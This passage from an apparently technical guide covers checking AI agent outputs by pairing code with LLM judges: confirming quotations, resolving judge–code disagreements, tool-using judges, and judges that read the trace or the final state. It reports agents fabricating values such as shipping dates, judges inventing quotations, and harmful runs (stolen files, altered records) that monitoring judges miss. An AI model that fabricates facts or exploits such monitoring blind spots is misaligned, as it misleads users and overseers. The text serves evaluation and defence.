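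*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses a similar split. It compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact matching for fields such as identifiers and a language model for free text. Its verdicts agreed with the labels on 98% of 450 runs, a higher rate than judges achieved alone.

Narrow questions seem to help even when a model does the whole check. When Meyer and colleagues had a judge assess customer service calls against general written requirements, it agreed with their program on 76 of 88 calls. When they gave it explicit checks, each with a value, a tolerance and the relevant part of the call, it agreed on 85. They changed the questions and the evidence together, so either could explain the gain.

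In *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026), the model that writes the answer also supplies the records, and code then checks the names, numbers and evidence that each record cites. This check rejected 80.3% of the claims by GPT-4o-mini and 47.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are not hallucination rates, because most rejected claims cited the wrong type of evidence, and some failed only because the record had 2400.0 where the source had 2400.00. The check also misses any fact in the answer that the model leaves out of the records. A separate model should extract the records, and code can then confirm that every number in the answer appears in at least one of them.

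### Code that confirms the judge's quotations

A judge can invent the passage it quotes, and a program can catch this:

1. The judge returns each quotation with the number of the evidence it came from.
2. Code removes formatting from both texts and searches for the quotation in that piece of evidence.
3. If the quotation is missing, the code asks the judge again or marks the verdict as unconfirmed.

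Formatting greatly affects whether code can match a quotation to its source. *TenetBench* (2026) checked 1,343 quotations that a judge had taken from the answers it was assessing. Of these, 62% matched word for word, another 288 matched once the check ignored formatting symbols, and 133 were shortened or reordered. The remaining 85, about 6%, didn't appear in the answer at all. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) found 90% of 5.4 million quotations in their sources, and some of the failures occurred only because the database stored quotation marks with an added backslash.

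The numbering also lets code reject a quotation from the agent's own earlier messages. It can't establish that a real quotation supports the claim.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reading to deal with that. Two model calls propose quotations for or against a claim, and code confirms that each quotation exists. Another call then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing which side proposed it. Code counts a quotation only if the two readings agree, and derives the verdict from the quotations it counts.

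On 300 claims with fixed evidence, a single small judge was right on 186. Replacing its verdict whenever this procedure reached one raised that to 195, but taking the majority of five verdicts from the same judge gave 196 with similar compute. The procedure alone was right on only 153 to 164, because it reached no verdict on almost half of the claims. Confirming quotations takes little enough compute to do routinely, but the extra roles did no better here than repeating the judge.

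### When code and the judge disagree

A developer shouldn't simply let one method overrule the other. The right response depends on what each of them found:

| Code | Judge | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't find the value | Passes the claim | The agent calculated or reworded it | Recompute it from the passages the judge quotes |
| Finds a different value in the right field | Passes the claim | The judge overlooked or excused the error | Keep the flag |
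| Finds the value | Flags what the claim says about it | The value belongs to something else | Keep the flag |
| Finds the value in the right field | Finds no evidence | The judge missed the passage | Show it the passage and ask again |

If the disagreement remains, a person should decide. Until then, the result should be "unresolved" rather than "hallucinated". Human annotators found a proper source for 57% of the numbers that the checker from Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't certify in one sample, and 72% in another, so treating every uncertified number as false would have been wrong more often than right.

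Letting code overrule the judge automatically can lower accuracy. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a fact-checker in which code changes a verdict to "not enough information" if the rest of the judge's reply doesn't support it. In one case, the judge correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The code detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Asking the judge again might have kept the correct reasoning. On one set of real-world claims, these rules lowered accuracy by six points.

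The replacement procedure in this team's other study did better, raising each judge's accuracy by 3 to 10 points, but it also overturned four or five of every 100 correct verdicts. Before letting a rule overrule a judge, a developer can test it on labelled answers and count how many wrong verdicts it corrects and how many correct ones it overturns.

### A judge that can open the database

A judge with tools, such as database queries or web search, falls between a fixed program and a judge that only reads. Shi and colleagues built AJ-Bench to measure how much the tools help. It has 155 tasks and 516 agent runs labelled as successes or failures. For the file, database and office tasks, the benchmark replays the agent's actions to restore the final state so the judge can inspect it.

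The team tested two models as judges, with and without tools. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, reading only | With tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
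| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Tools raised the average by about 13 points for each model. Database tasks, the closest case to a shop's order system, gained least with both models. This may be because the trace of a database task already contains the queries and their results as text, while a trace of clicks in PowerPoint shows little about the finished slides.

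A better model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini averaged with them. Allowing more tool calls helped DeepSeek on every task where the team varied the limit, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

If a program can inspect the final state, it may do better than a judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The program agreed with people on 113 and the judge on 95. The judge worked from screenshots, while the program read the applications' data directly. Much of the gap may come from this difference in access to information.

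### The trace, the final state or both

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared three judges for detecting harm, such as stolen files or altered records. All three used the same model and the same definition of harm. One read the trace, another instead had read-only tools for inspecting the files or applications the agent had used, and the third had both.

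| Test set | Harmful runs | Trace only | Final state only | Either of those two judges | One judge with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and command line | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| Desktop applications | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

The two judges missed different cases. Of the 127 harmful runs, 33 were caught only by the judge that inspected the final state and 10 only by the judge that read the trace. In most of those 10, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction without changing anything the other judge could find.

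One judge with both sources did slightly worse than two separate judges, although the gaps on the first two test sets are only one run each. The drop in checking was clearer. With the trace's account of events already available, the judge averaged 12.6 tool calls on the 150 desktop runs, about half the 24.1 averaged by the judge without the trace.

Flagging a run when either judge flags it widens coverage but also produces more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, it gave 15 false alarms, compared with 6 for the trace judge alone. The judge without the trace also returned no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs, which the table leaves out.

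### Keeping support and truth apart

Combining the two verdicts makes sense for harm, because evidence from either source is enough, but not for hallucinations, because the two sources are evidence about different questions. If a judge with database access is told to check only whether the answer is correct, it will pass the 5 March date even though the agent guessed it.

The safest arrangement uses two calls:

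1. The first judge receives the text that was in the agent's context window and has no tools. It decides whether that text supports each claim.
2. The second judge receives the claims, the date of the run and read-only access to the database. It decides whether each claim is true.
3. Code stores the two verdicts in separate fields, and neither can change the other.

The second judge needs the data as they were during the run, for the same reason that a re-run query does.

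A developer who can run only one judge should have it decide whether the conversation history supports the claim, and quote the relevant passage, before it makes any tool calls. Code can then confirm that the quotation comes from a result the agent received and not from one the judge fetched. However, the findings on investigation effort suggest that this judge will check the database less thoroughly.

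Inspecting the final state is also expensive. With GPT-4.1, each desktop run cost Setia and colleagues about $0.51 without the trace and $0.27 with it. They recommend running such a judge once over a set of test tasks and turning what it finds into fixed checks. For example, if the judge found that an agent often guesses shipping dates, the shop could add a check that every shipping date in an answer matches one in the tool results for that order.
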